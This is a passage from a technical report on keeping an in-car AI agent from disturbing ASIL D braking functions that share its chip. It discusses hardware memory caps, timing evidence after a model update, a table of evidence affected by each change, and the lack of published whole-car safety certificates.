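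In comments on the draft of AMC 20-193 published by the UK CAA (2020), a reviewer addressed this problem for aviation software in general. The reviewer proposed a note requiring developers to show that a later modification hadn't compromised robust partitioning, or else to run the tests on the real chip that they had skipped the first time. The final text doesn't include the note, but the same reasoning applies to a car. If the original case relied on separate testing, the separation must still hold after the update.

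Advocates of strict partitioning reply that the safety case needn't depend on the model. If the hardware enforces a memory budget for the agent, engineers only have to show that the braking check meets its deadline when the agent uses the whole budget. Suppose the check has to finish within 2 ms, and that it needs 0.8 ms of computation and at most 2,000 memory reads, even with an empty cache. If the budget ensures that no read takes longer than 500 nanoseconds, the reads take at most 1 ms and the check finishes within 1.8 ms, whichever model the agent runs. Without the budget, reads might take 650 nanoseconds each, and the check could then take 2.1 ms and miss its deadline.

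This reply is convincing if the 500-nanosecond figure holds for every traffic pattern the cap permits. Two models that each read 60 GB per second can cause different delays if one spreads its reads across the memory banks and the other concentrates them on a few. Engineers who measured the delay only with the old model would have to measure it again. The cap also has to work even if the agent doesn't limit its own traffic. Promwad considers a QM program that limits its own traffic inadequate as evidence for ASIL D.

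Some experimental evidence supports enforcing limits in hardware. Benz developed AXI-REALM, an extension to a chip's internal connections, and reports that on an automotive-grade system it restored the performance of time-critical programs that accelerators' data transfers had slowed. A safety case would also need a figure for the longest possible delay on the carmaker's own chip.

The table shows which evidence a new model can affect and what would keep it valid.

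| Change | Evidence at risk | What would keep it valid |
|---|---|---|
| More memory traffic, or a different pattern | Running times of the braking check | A hardware cap and a delay limit that holds for every permitted pattern |
| 90 seconds of continuous work instead of ten | Temperature and clock-speed tests | A power cap, or running times measured at the lowest clock speed |
| A larger model | Review of the memory tables | Spare memory assigned to the agent from the start |
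| Different commands | Tests of how often the agent sends an unwanted command | For dangerous commands, checks outside the agent. For the rest, only new tests |

Enforced limits let a carmaker replace the agent's model without repeating all the braking tests. They don't guarantee that the agent will still be useful, because a larger model may run too slowly within the old limits. If the carmaker then raises the limits to speed it up, the timing evidence no longer applies.

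### Public certificates for complete systems

No public certificate appears to cover a production car that runs an AI agent on the same chip as ASIL D functions. Suppliers advertise certificates and ratings for components, such as the QNX Hypervisor, Red Hat's Linux and Qualcomm's safety island, rather than for a whole car.

A carmaker may have made an adequate safety case without publishing it. ISO 26262 requires an independent assessment for the highest safety levels but doesn't require anyone to publish it, and carmakers usually treat safety cases as confidential. A buyer or outside researcher may be able to find out that a car uses a certified hypervisor, but generally can't find out whether anyone tested the car's braking functions with the agent running at full load.
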